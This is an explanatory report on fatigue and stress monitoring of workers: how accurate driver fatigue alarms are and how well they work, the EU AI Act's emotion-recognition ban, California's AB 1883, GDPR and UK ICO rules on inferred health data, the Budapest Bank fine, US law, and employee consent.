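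Those ratios show how strongly an alarm is linked to danger, but not how often a system fails to sound one when it should. A near-crash was 16 times more likely when Subaru's built-in camera system gave an alarm, yet the system caught only about 10% of the severe events, missed mild and moderate fatigue entirely, and had a false alarm rate of 33%. NRMA calls Guardian "highly effective" but gives no comparable detection rate for it.

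CardioWheel performed worst. Drivers kept moving their hands, so the wheel lost too much data to raise any heart-rate alarms, even though their driving was clearly deteriorating.

There is less evidence for headbands. Wenco, which sells the LifeBand to mines, calls its measurements "highly accurate". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted that description in its analysis of the Californian bill and wrote that whether such tools work as advertised "remains an open question".

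Sleep data have some predictive value. *Sleep, time, and space*, a review of fatigue in pilots, lorry drivers and astronauts, summarises a study in which Mollicone and colleagues estimated the fatigue of 106 lorry drivers from motion-sensor records of their sleep. Each extra point on the fatigue scale was associated with 7.8% more hard braking. The median score across all driving hours was 5.9, and the most tired 5% of hours scored 12.8 or more. If the increase compounds from point to point, a driver at 12.8 would brake hard about 1.7 times as often as a driver at the median. But only 58% of hard braking happened in the more tired half of the hours, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The predictions are good enough to improve a roster but much too weak to identify the driver who is about to fall asleep.

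NRMA reports that drivers who failed a three-minute test before a shift had about nine more lane deviations and up to 24 more near-crashes on the drive that followed. However, a driver who passes at six in the evening may be struggling by three in the morning. In its *Review of Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology* (2019), Australia's National Heavy Vehicle Regulator therefore judges such tests unsuitable for detecting fatigue during a journey.

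### What alarms achieve on the road

The freight fleet mentioned above first ran its cameras silently, so nobody received a warning. The company then switched on the alarms, and later the monitoring centre also began alerting dispatchers, who could talk to the driver, recommend a break or send a replacement. The records covered 342 lorries and almost 80 million kilometres. Compared with the silent period, and after adjustment for hours driven, fatigue events fell by 66% with alarms alone and by 94% when dispatchers were alerted as well. Results were similar for the 16 lorries that ran in all three periods.

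Several limitations make these figures less reliable. Seeing Machines paid for the analysis and employed one of the analysts. The company studied already had a strong safety programme and may have made other changes during the study. It introduced the three stages one after another and did not assign drivers to them at random. The analysts also did not know who was driving, so they could not tell whether the same drivers had improved.

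Other fleets have reported large falls too. Lenné and Fitzharris (2016), in *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets*, followed 49 lorries at three South African companies for five months and found that fatigue events fell by about 93%, although Lenné had joined Seeing Machines two years earlier. National Express' *Fatigue Headlines* (2020), a bus operator's one-page summary of its own trial, reports a 50% fall after the operator turned on the vibrating seats.

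The Australian project also ran a randomised trial, which is better evidence because it compared drivers with alarms to drivers without them. According to the Australian Automobile Association's *New research delivers guide for using fatigue-detection devices in vehicles*, the researchers worked with staff from the telecoms company Telstra, a haulage firm and a chicken producer. NRMA reports that Guardian's alarms cut fatigue events by 55%, hard braking by 48% and hard cornering by 34%. Optalert, another eye-based system, cut critical drowsiness events by more than half, while the cars' lane-departure warnings made no difference. The drivers had no instructions about managing their fatigue, but those with Optalert napped more often and those with Guardian drank slightly more caffeine.

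So alarms probably prevent about half of fatigue events, and perhaps two-thirds. Their effect on crashes is less certain, because these results cover drowsiness and harsh driving, and crashes are too rare for most fleet studies to count reliably. NHVR's *Fatigue technology found to deliver safety benefits* (2020) quotes Andreas Blahous, a specialist at the regulator, as saying that the technology could be a "game changer" that helps prevent crashes. That is a reasonable inference from fewer drivers with closed eyes, though the 94% does not measure a reduction in deaths.

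### The EU's line between fatigue and emotion

The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work does not cover fatigue cameras, because Recital 18 treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. Its example is a system that detects tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Employers therefore need the ban's exception for medical or safety reasons only when they want to measure something that does count as an emotion.

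Stress is hard to classify because it has both physical and mental symptoms, and the Act does not say whether it is an emotion or a physical state. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a legal commentary, suggests that the Commission regards stress as an emotion, since its guidelines permit stress monitoring only under the exception. A wristband that reports "fatigue" may therefore be lawful in cases where one that reports "stress" from much the same pulse data is not.

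The European Commission reads the exception narrowly:

- **Medical reasons** cover therapy with devices that carry the CE mark for medical products. They also cover help for employees with autism and better access for those who are blind or deaf. They do not cover the detection of burnout or depression, general stress monitoring, or measurements of motivation and job satisfaction.
- **Safety reasons** mean protecting life and health. An employer can't rely on them to prevent theft or fraud.
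- The use must be strictly necessary, and the employer has to limit how long it lasts and how many people it affects. The test is objective and does not depend on what the employer says it needs. If a less intrusive method would do the same job, the employer should use that instead.
- The employer may not use the data for anything else.

The Commission suggests that employers obtain a written expert opinion beforehand and adds that they must consult workers where employment law requires it.

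In one of its examples, an employer may not use AI devices to measure employees' anxiety or boredom in general, but may do so if stress or poor concentration would create a specific danger, as it could for someone who operates dangerous machines or handles dangerous chemicals. A chemical plant could thus fit a technician with a stress sensor while they transfer a toxic liquid, but could not keep it running through lunch or bring up the readings at the technician's annual review.

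Emotion recognition systems that qualify for the exception are "high-risk" under the Act. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AI built into products regulated by other EU safety laws, including many medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The limits on the exception already apply because they are part of the ban. So for the next year, the chemical plant must be able to justify its stress sensor, but the sensor's maker does not yet have to meet the detailed standards.

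A fatigue camera falls outside this classification because it isn't an emotion recognition system. It could still be high-risk on another ground if the employer intended to use it to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. Wolters Kluwer warns that the safety exception does not automatically permit all fatigue detection and that employers must still consider less invasive methods. That is sound advice, but a system that only detects fatigue doesn't need the exception, so the obligation comes mainly from data protection law.

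### One sentence in California's law

Section 1581(b) of California's AB 1883 covers safety in a single sentence. In the GovBuddy copy of the statute, it leaves an employer free to use surveillance technology "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of subdivision (a), which contains the bans on inferring emotions and collecting neural data.

That sentence can be read in two ways. If the condition applies only to the word "otherwise", safety is an exception to the two bans, so an employer may use any tool to ensure safety but may use a tool for other purposes only if it neither infers emotions nor collects neural data. If the condition applies to both halves of the sentence, the bans hold even for safety tools, and the sentence merely confirms that other tools remain lawful.

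Suppose a Californian mine gives its drivers a headband that reads their brainwaves and uses AI to warn them when they are getting drowsy. The band measures the activity of the central nervous system, so the mine is collecting neural data. This is lawful only if safety is an exception. Otherwise, the mine breaks the law as soon as drivers start using the band, even if it prevents a fatal accident. An eye camera would probably be lawful either way, because fatigue is not obviously an "emotional state" and a picture of an eyelid is not a measurement of the nervous system. The EU ban would cover neither device, because both detect fatigue rather than emotion.

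The wording slightly favours an exception. There is no comma after "otherwise", which ties the condition to that word. Courts also prefer not to treat a provision as pointless, and this sentence would be pointless if it only confirmed what subdivision (a) already implies.

The bill's history is harder to interpret. The Assembly's floor analysis of May 2026 describes a version that protected safety tools only if they contained no AI that drew inferences from emotional or neural data. That version would clearly have banned the headband. Legislators removed the restriction over the summer, which suggests they meant to relax the rule. But they also rewrote the main ban to cover only tools with AI, so the new reference to subdivision (a) may be a shorter way to state the same restriction. The drafts on CalMatters don't resolve the doubt. The official summary of one summer draft listed safety among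 the bill's exemptions, and the summary of the next draft dropped it, although the sentence in the bill stayed the same.

Journalists have tended to assume that the law makes an exception. HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of emotional AI at work* describes one for technology designed to "ensure safety". HR Dive wrote that the law would permit surveillance tools for that purpose. For something like an ordinary camera, that is true whether or not the law makes this exception.

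The best argument against a safety exception is that it would have no limits. The Assembly Appropriations Committee thought an employer might face enforcement for using a security camera whose AI can detect a person's unease. With an exception, the employer could answer that uneasy people sometimes turn violent. The EU would ask whether the camera was strictly necessary and what else the employer did with the data, but section 1581(b) contains no such tests. In April, when the restriction was still in the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named SmartCap as an example of neural data collection and noted that Wenco markets it for safety while the customer owns the data. A court that looked mainly to the law's purpose could well prefer the narrower reading, and until a court decides, a mine that can use cameras has little reason to risk using headbands.

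### Alerts that stay in the cab

The least intrusive detector warns the operator and leaves no record for the employer. The EU already requires this of the drowsiness warning systems that Article 6 of the General Safety Regulation (2019/2144) makes compulsory in new cars, vans, lorries and buses. These systems may not record continuously, and they may keep only the data they need for their purpose within a "closed-loop system". No third party may have access to the data at any time, and they must delete it immediately after processing, so a haulage company can't find out afterwards that its driver received a warning.

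This regulation governs how manufacturers build vehicles. It doesn't stop an employer from installing a second dashboard camera that sends video to a supervisor, provided the employer follows data protection rules. In Australia, most operations that use the technology alert both the driver and the company, according to NHVR's *Fatigue and Distraction Detection Technology*.

Employers have a serious reason to want fatigue alerts sent to them as well as to the driver. A driver with a late delivery may hear the alarm and carry on, whereas a dispatcher can move the deadline. In the freight fleet, alarms alone removed about 66 of every 100 fatigue events, and alerting the company removed another 28. Even if other safety measures account for half of that further reduction, the rest is a lot to give up when the vehicle weighs 40 tonnes. National Express also says it gave 31 drivers extra welfare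 support after fatigue events, which it could hardly have done without knowing who they were.

Workers object that an employer who knows which of them were tired can also discipline them for it. The committee's analysis of AB 1883 cites an investigation in which the charity Oxfam noted that employers such as Amazon often present surveillance as a safety measure while worker groups complain of high injury rates in the same warehouses. Drivers in the Australian trial found Guardian less of a privacy concern than they had expected, but more of a hindrance. One driver told NHVR's researchers that the technology was like "a mate in the cab that taps you on the shoulder", though it also sends video to head office.

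Another objection is that monitoring makes fatigue the driver's problem when the employer's timetable may have caused it. *Fatigue among heavy vehicle drivers*, an analysis of Guardian data from more than 140,000 shifts at four companies, offers some support for this. The system detected 2,290 fatigue events, or about one in every 61 shifts, and 63% of them happened between 6 pm and 6 am. Drivers who started in the afternoon or evening had more events than those who started in the morning, and had them sooner. An employer can respond by changing the roster, without filming anybody. Some freight has to move at night, so better rosters would reduce the need for alarms but not remove it.

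An employer could also choose a design between a private alarm and a supervisor with a video archive. The monitoring centre could check the three-second clip, tell the dispatcher only that the driver needs a break, and delete everything at the end of the shift. That would probably keep most of the extra safety benefit, which comes from somebody intervening while the driver is still on the road.

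## The case for allowing it under data-protection rules

The EU's 1989 directive on health and safety at work makes employers responsible for workers' health "in every aspect related to the work". This duty covers mental health as well as physical safety, and includes psychosocial risks such as overload or bullying, which arise from the way work is organised. Few office jobs are dangerous enough for the safety argument to apply, but some employers think the law should still let them look for early signs of strain.

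Supporters of AI analysis complain that staff surveys, the usual way to learn how employees are coping, are slow. If a company surveys its staff every March and a team becomes overloaded in April, management may not hear about it for almost a year, and somebody could be on sick leave by then. People also hide strain from their managers. Calendars and message servers already hold records that change every day, and a sudden rise in late meetings and midnight replies might prompt a manager to move a deadline.

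Companies cite trade secrets, cyber security and productivity, as well as health, as reasons for using such tools, according to a Personnel Today report on a study led by Phoebe Moore of the University of Essex for the Institute for the Future of Work. An employer who mainly wants higher output can also cite health, so a regulator has to look at what the employer does with the scores.

Some regulators judge these tools case by case. They accept that an employer may have a good reason for monitoring, then ask whether it is necessary, proportionate and transparent. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes this approach in *Data protection and monitoring workers*. In one of its examples, an employer finds that a few remote workers started later than they recorded, and responds by giving senior managers access to webcam images. The ICO considers this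 likely to be unlawful because the employer could have checked log-in times instead. One could answer the complaint about slow surveys similarly, since an employer could ask four short questions every month.

### Is a stress score health data?

Suppose an EU firm with 500 office staff buys a stress dashboard. The software counts each person's meetings and evening messages, analyses their wording, and produces a weekly score from 0 to 100 that HR and line managers can see. Calendar entries and typed words are not biometric data, so on the European Commission's reading the AI Act's ban does not apply. That leaves the GDPR as the main legal limit.

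Much depends on whether the score counts as health data, which the GDPR defines as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal their health status. The firm might object that stress is not an illness and that the software never saw a medical record. Three judgments of the EU's Court of Justice weaken that objection:

- In 2022, the Court considered a Lithuanian law that led to the online publication of officials' declarations, including their partners' names. A reader could deduce an official's sexual orientation from the name. The Court held that data which reveal a sensitive fact indirectly get the same protection as data that state it.
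- In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that the protection applies whether or not the deduction is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to make it.
- In 2024, it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data, even though the customer may be buying it for somebody else.

None of these cases concerned stress scores, but the reasoning applies to them fairly easily. The firm can't avoid the rules by arguing that its scores are often wrong. A score labelled "burnout risk" is almost certainly health data, a "stress" score probably is, and a bare count of meetings probably isn't. The hardest to classify is a "workload index" that the software calculates from the same records without mentioning health.

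The ICO's practical test for such cases used to include how certain an inference was, but the ICO dropped this factor in April 2024, according to its *What is special category data?* Its draft guidance of March 2026, *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*, instead bases the test on whether the organisation intends to infer something sensitive, or to treat someone differently because of such an inference. Under that test, a workload index becomes health data once HR uses it to decide who might need counselling. The Court's test is stricter because it does not depend on intention.

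### Two legal grounds

Any use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is one of them, but it is seldom valid between employer and employee. An employer could instead cite its legal obligation to protect its staff's health, but that duty is general, and the employer can meet it in many other ways. By contrast, a haulage company that records driving hours can cite a specific rule requiring it.

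That leaves "legitimate interests", the most flexible basis. The firm has to show that it has a legitimate aim, that the dashboard is necessary for it, and that the employees' interests don't outweigh it. Preventing burnout is a legitimate aim. Necessity is harder to show, because overtime records and conversations might reveal the same overload. On the balance of interests, the ICO says that a miner would reasonably expect to wear a tracking device but an office worker would not. It also warns that this basis may be unsuitable if workers would probably object if they knew what the employer was doing. In research that ICO (2023) published with its guidance, 70% of people said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive.

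If the score is health data, a legitimate interest is not enough. Article 9 prohibits the use of special category data unless one of its own conditions applies, and legitimate interests are not among them. According to the ICO's *What are the rules on special category data?*, an organisation with no matching condition cannot use the data, however good its reason. Apart from explicit consent, the firm has two realistic options. It could rely on the condition for duties under employment law, but it would need to identify a law that authorises the processing and contains safeguards. Or it could use the condition for preventive and occupational medicine, which requires a professional bound by secrecy to handle the data or take responsibility for it. The Court of Justice confirmed in December 2023 that an employer relying on this second condition also needs a basis under Article 6.

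Under the medical condition for processing, an occupational health service might be able to run the dashboard, but line managers could not browse the scores. A product that gives stress scores to managers is therefore the hardest version to justify.

### Assessing the risk and telling employees

Before switching the dashboard on, the firm must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written analysis of the risks and of how the firm will reduce them. European regulators list nine warning signs and say that a project with two of them usually needs a DPIA. The dashboard has at least four: it scores people, monitors them systematically, uses sensitive data and concerns employees, whom the regulators regard as vulnerable. If the firm can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before going ahead.

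The employer must also tell employees what it collects, why, on what legal basis, who receives the scores and how long it keeps them. A sentence in the staff handbook about "improving wellbeing" would not be enough. Employees can ask for a copy of their data, including the score and the messages behind it, and the employer must normally provide it within a month. They can dispute a score that is wrong, though it is hard to prove that they were not stressed on a particular day.

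If the firm relies on legitimate interests, employees can also object for reasons related to their own situation. Someone with an anxiety disorder might object that the scoring makes it worse. The firm would then have to stop scoring that person unless it had compelling grounds that outweighed the employee's interests, so the software must be able to exclude individual employees.

Article 22 sets stricter limits on decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. If the dashboard automatically took high scorers off the promotion list, the firm would need their explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Having a manager make the final decision might not avoid these limits. In a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit agency whose scores lenders used to accept or refuse customers, the Court of Justice held that producing a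 score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A manager who promotes people strictly in order of their stress scores would be in much the same position as those lenders. In 2025, the Court added that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data.

### Keeping scores out of personnel files

The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping a stress score, so the firm has to justify the period it chooses by its purpose for keeping the score. If the aim is to help people before they become ill, a score may be useful for a week or so but hardly ever after a year, so the firm should probably delete scores after a few weeks. Purpose limitation also prevents the firm from later using the scores to choose whom to make redundant.

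It is less clear who inside the company may see employees' health data. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that the rules on occupational medicine do not themselves require an employer to keep this data from all of the person's colleagues. But national law or the GDPR's general duty to keep data secure may require it.

The ICO gives more practical advice in *Data protection and workers' health information*. It suggests keeping health information in a separate database or behind separate access controls, or, for paper records, in a sealed envelope in a locked cabinet. Medical details should stay with health professionals as far as possible, and a manager usually needs to know only whether someone is fit to work. In one example, an employer commissions a report on a worker who has been ill for a long time. The employer asks whether the worker can return and what changes they would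 need, but not what the illness is. A stress dashboard could work the same way. An occupational nurse would see the score and talk to the employee, and the manager would hear only that the employee should have fewer calls for two weeks.

### Budapest Bank

On 8 February 2022, the Hungarian regulator applied these rules in a decision against Budapest Bank. The bank recorded all its customer service calls and used software to analyse the new recordings every night. According to Lewis Silkin, a British law firm, the software looked for keywords, silences and people talking over each other, and measured the speed, volume and tone of speech. It then estimated the customers' emotions and listed the customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees chose from the list whom to call back. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

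The software also analysed the employees' voices. According to another law firm's summary, CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*, the bank used the results to rate the quality of call handlers' work and make them more efficient. The bank had no system of safeguards for these employees.

The authority discovered the practice by chance during another case and opened an investigation in 2021. The bank argued that the system stored no identifiable data, but each call had a number that staff could link to a customer. The bank had not told customers about the analysis, saying this would have made call introductions too long. Nobody could object either, because the system could not exclude individuals. *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Hungarian authority's summary on the European Data Protection Board's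 website, notes that the bank planned and ran the system knowing this.

The bank relied on its legitimate interest in keeping customers and improving efficiency. This failed for several reasons:

- It combined different purposes in one assessment, so it never established which analysis was necessary for which purpose.
- It did not properly examine the effects on people, and played down serious risks to their rights.
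- The safeguards it counted in its favour, such as notice and the right to object, existed only on paper.
- The software was poor at recognising emotions. An inaccurate tool can't achieve its purpose well enough to justify the intrusion.

The last reason also matters in other cases because it makes accuracy a legal question. An employer with good intentions will still struggle to show that its stress scores are necessary if they are little better than guesses.

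The authority found breaches of eleven provisions of the GDPR, listed here by subject:

| Subject | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | Article 5(1)(a) |
| Purpose limitation | Article 5(1)(b) |
| Legal basis, and reuse for a new purpose | Articles 6(1) and 6(4) |
| Clear information for the people concerned | Articles 12(1) and 13 |
| Right to object, including to marketing | Articles 21(1) and 21(2) |
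| Appropriate measures; data protection by design and by default | Articles 24(1), 25(1) and 25(2) |

Article 22, on automated decisions, is not on the list. Lewis Silkin reports that the authority nevertheless considered the ranking an automated decision because it influenced the employees who made the calls. The law firm questioned this because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The later Schufa judgment brought EU law closer to the Hungarian view, though a list of customers to call back affects people much less than the refused loan in that case.

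The authority fined the bank 250 million forints, or about €650,000. It ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to continue the rest of the processing only if it complied with the GDPR. The order was milder for employees, as the bank had to limit the analysis of their data to what its purpose required and inform them properly.

Lawyers differ on how much emotion analysis the decision allows. CMS stresses that the authority did not declare AI analysis of calls unlawful in general, but hinted that only free and informed consent could justify it. According to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022), the full decision accepts emotion analysis only in rare situations, such as the treatment of some patients. If both are right, case-by-case assessment would rule out nearly all such analysis of employees, because they can rarely give free consent. The AI Act has since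 banned most analysis of employees' emotions from their voices, so the decision now matters most for tools outside that ban, such as the text-based dashboard.

### What the pending amendments would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a "Digital Omnibus" separate from the one that amended the AI Act. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, so every step described above remains the law for now.

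A leaked draft would have limited special protection to data that reveal a sensitive trait directly, which would have excluded many inferred scores. This change would have helped stress dashboards most, but the Commission removed it before publishing the formal proposal, as Brandstätter (2025) reports in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved", according to Newman (2025) in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

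The member states have resisted other proposals. They want to keep the present definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A narrower definition might have let a vendor argue that scores without names were not personal data in its hands. The member states would also clarify the rules on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text had also dropped the Commission's changes to Article 22.

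Two of the Commission's proposals could still affect the dashboard. One would add a condition to Article 9 for developing and operating AI systems. The condition is aimed at sensitive data that remain in a system despite efforts to keep them out, so it would be a poor fit for software designed to infer stress. However, an official opinion summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard found the condition's scope unclear and called for amendments.

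The other would let organisations refuse a request for access, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. This could matter a great deal to employees, who often want their data for a dispute about pay or dismissal. Uber drivers have used access requests in this way. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights and could make misuse at work harder to uncover. An employee who suspects that a stress score cost them a promotion might have no other way to find out.

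### The UK regulator's guidance

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it, most recently through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The ICO is revising some of its guidance as a result, but its main advice on monitoring still stands. The ICO's *Employment practices and data protection* uses "must" for legal requirements, "should" for what the ICO expects unless the employer has a good reason to act differently, and "could" for options.

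Under the guidance, an employer must identify a legal basis, tell workers about the monitoring and collect no more information than it needs. It should ask workers or their union for their views first. It must keep health information particularly secure and should limit access to people who need it. The guidance lists a separate database only as something an employer "could" use, so an employer might keep stress scores in its general HR system without breaking the law if its access controls were good enough.

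The ICO's advice on messages, in *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers*, is the most relevant to the dashboard. An employer that wants to monitor emails and messages must complete a DPIA. The employer would struggle to justify reading the content if traffic data, such as the number of messages and when they were sent, served the purpose. The dashboard's supplier would therefore have to explain what the wording of messages adds to a count of those sent after 10 pm. The ICO also asks employers to consider excluding some communications from monitoring, such as emails to union representatives. It warns that data on device activity can easily include messages about someone's health.

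Under the ICO's *What if we carry out health monitoring?*, the rules for tools that measure health also cover mental wellbeing. The ICO accepts that an employer may want to reduce sickness absence, but the monitoring must be a necessary and proportionate way to do so. It is less strict about voluntary schemes, such as a fitness app that staff can ignore or stop using without consequences. Its advice on health information contrasts such schemes with a warehouse where workers must wear a device that can also measure heart rate. The company asks workers to consent to the extra measurement so that it can assess their fitness as part of their performance, but the ICO considers that consent invalid.

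The ICO also tells employers that analytics can produce incorrect inferences about workers. It says workers should be able to see the results and challenge them, particularly in performance reviews.

The UK now differs from the EU on automated decisions. The 2025 Act relaxed the general restriction but kept a stricter rule for special category data. An employer that lets software make significant decisions using health data needs explicit consent, or must show that the decision is necessary for a contract or that the law requires or authorises it. In the last two cases, it also needs a reason of substantial public interest. Whether a stress score counts as health data therefore matters even more in the UK, because an employer could automate decisions much more freely if the score were only a workload index.

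### The United States

American federal law has no general equivalent of the GDPR. An employee's protection depends on whether a tool counts as a medical examination, who holds the data and which state the employee works in.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) applies to employers with at least 15 employees. They may not require a current employee to take a medical examination, or ask questions likely to reveal a disability, unless this is "job-related and consistent with business necessity". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the ADA at work, generally expects objective evidence that a medical condition is impairing the employee's work or making them dangerous. An employer would find it hard to justify screening a whole office for burnout on that basis, but it may offer voluntary examinations as part of a health programme.

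The commission defines a medical examination as a procedure or test that seeks information about someone's physical or mental impairments or health. It considers, among other things, whether a health professional interprets the results, whether the test measures bodily responses and whether its purpose is to reveal an impairment. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court applied the rule to a personality test that a rental chain gave employees seeking promotion. The court held that the test was a medical examination because its designers had intended it at least partly to reveal mental illness, even though the company said it wanted to learn about employees' personalities, not their health.

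By that reasoning, a tool that screens employees for depression is probably a medical examination, even if the employer calls it a wellbeing app. A dashboard that counts meetings probably isn't, and a general stress score falls in between. Using a pulse sensor would strengthen the argument that a tool is a medical examination.

How the employer must store the results also depends on this classification. The ADA requires employers to keep medical information from examinations confidential and in separate medical files. Supervisors may be told only about necessary work restrictions and adjustments, while first-aid staff and government investigators may learn more in some circumstances. This is a legal duty, so it is stricter than the ICO's suggestion of a separate database. But it does not cover a score that comes from ordinary work records rather than a medical examination or inquiry, so this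 part of the ADA would not stop an employer from putting such a score in the personnel file.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) usually doesn't fill that gap, though many employees would expect it to. Its privacy rule binds health insurers, most healthcare providers, the clearing houses that process their data, and companies that handle data for them. An employer that buys a stress dashboard is none of these, and even a hospital's employment records about its own staff fall outside the rule. HIPAA may apply if the tool is part of the company's health insurance plan, in which case the plan can't simply pass an employee's results to the personnel department for decisions about their job.

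California gives employees more rights through its Consumer Privacy Act, which has covered them fully since January 2023 if they work for a business above certain size or data thresholds. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the main rights are to learn what personal information a business has collected and why, to have it deleted, and to limit the use of sensitive information to certain necessary purposes. Each right has exceptions. The law's definition of personal information includes inferences about a person's psychological trends, so an employee could ask to see a stress score as well as the calendar data behind it.

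The state's privacy regulations, in force since 1 January 2026, add duties similar to the GDPR's. A business must assess the risks before it uses automated processing to infer an employee's health, behaviour or performance from systematic observation. If the processing began before 2026, the business has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. From 1 January 2027, employers that use automated technology to make significant decisions, including on pay, promotion and dismissal, must give notice in advance and explain the system on request. They must also let employees opt out, with some exceptions, such as when an employee can appeal to someone who can change the decision.

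These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer can avoid them by having a manager who understands the score, considers other information and has the authority to disagree with the score. California's new ban on inferring emotional states takes effect on the same day, so some tools might be banned outright. The privacy rules will matter more for scores that a court might not regard as emotional, such as workload or fatigue.

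### Do the rules prevent misuse?

Supporters of this approach can point to safeguards that apply before any harm occurs. A DPIA should reveal a bad plan while it is still easy to abandon, and notifying employees lets them object before the employer uses a score against them. If occupational health keeps the scores, a manager can't consult them when deciding on a promotion. Data-protection rules also cover the analysis of text and calendars, which probably falls outside the AI Act's ban.

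The weakness is that employers carry out most of these checks on themselves. Nobody outside the company normally reads a DPIA unless the company consults the regulator or someone complains. Budapest Bank's assessment found that its system posed a high risk, but the bank kept using it. The investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021, about 40 months, so the fine came to roughly €16,000 a month. It is still the largest of the 75 Hungarian fines in Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties. A large employer could treat such a fine as a cost of doing business, although the order to stop is harder to absorb.

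In a similar British case, the ICO ordered Serco Leisure in 2024 to stop using facial recognition to record its employees' attendance. By then the company had already scanned more than 2,000 people at 38 leisure centres.

A ban also relies on someone enforcing it after a breach, but an employee or a vendor can recognise an illegal tool more easily than they can judge whether an unpublished balancing test was adequate. Data protection rules are most effective at preventing breaches when someone other than the employer can refuse a tool. In Germany, the works council, which employees elect, must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. It could refuse the stress dashboard, or insist that only the company doctor see the scores. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration panel decides, and the employer may not switch the system on until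 then.

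## The case for leaving the decision to employees

Some employees would like to know what a stress tool could reveal about them. Many people already wear watches that track their sleep and pulse, and someone who has burnt out once might welcome a warning before it happens again. A ban on emotional inference stops an employer from offering that warning even to an employee who asks for it. Supporters of employee choice find this perverse, because a law meant to protect people's control over their inner lives takes this decision away from them.

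On this view, most monitoring is wrong because employers impose it or hide it, and neither is true of a score that the employee requested. Consent also lets people with different needs choose differently. One call-centre agent may find a daily score useful, while another, who has an anxiety disorder, would dread it.

The case for leaving the decision to employees depends on whether they can refuse. If they sign up because the supervisor who allocates their shifts suggested it, their signatures are weak evidence of what they want.

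### What counts as consent under the GDPR

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. For health data, which probably include most stress scores, consent must also be explicit. People can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. In a dispute, the employer must prove that the consent was valid.

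The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains these conditions in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). Specific consent covers one purpose at a time, so an employer that wants to use stress scores both to offer breaks and to plan staffing must get separate consent for each use. Informed consent requires employees to know at least who is collecting the data, what kind of data it is, what it will be used for and that they can withdraw their consent.

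Consent is free only if people can refuse or withdraw it without being penalised. In one of the board's examples, a lifestyle app asks to use the phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need. When a user later withdraws permission, the app stops working properly. The board regards this as a penalty, so the original consent was never valid and the company must delete the data. In another example, a fashion retailer's customer withdraws consent and then gets general discounts instead of personal ones. The board accepts this because the customer has lost only a permissible incentive. By analogy, an employer could perhaps give people who join a stress programme more personal tips than their colleagues. But if joining came with a €500 bonus, employees who needed the money would feel penalised for refusing.

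### Why regulators doubt consent at work

European data-protection authorities have warned employers against relying on consent since 2001. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, restated the warning in *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017). It wrote that because employees depend on their employer, they are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent". It added that an employee who leaves a default setting unchanged has not consented by doing so. If a monitoring tool is on by default, an employer therefore cannot treat an employee's failure to switch it off as consent.

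The EDPB takes the same view. It thinks employees are unlikely to respond freely when an employer asks permission to install cameras, because they will fear the consequences of refusing even if the employer plans none. It accepts consent only in exceptional circumstances, where neither answer has any adverse consequences. Its example is a film crew working in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background, and gives those who do an equivalent desk elsewhere until the crew leaves.

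A stress tool differs from the film crew in almost every respect. It runs for months and produces sensitive data that may interest the manager who asked for permission, whereas the filming is brief, reveals little about anyone and gives the employer no reason to care who moved desks. An employer could reduce these differences by making the tool a short trial, keeping managers out of it and offering the same counselling to people who don't take part. The employer would then have an arguable case, but would still have to convince a regulator that employees could safely refuse.

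The Working Party was stricter about wearables that track employees' health. It thought valid consent "highly unlikely" and considered the processing unlawful even if an outside company collected the data and gave the employer only general trends. Its opinion interpreted the GDPR's predecessor and is not binding, but the EDPB relies on it in its own guidance.

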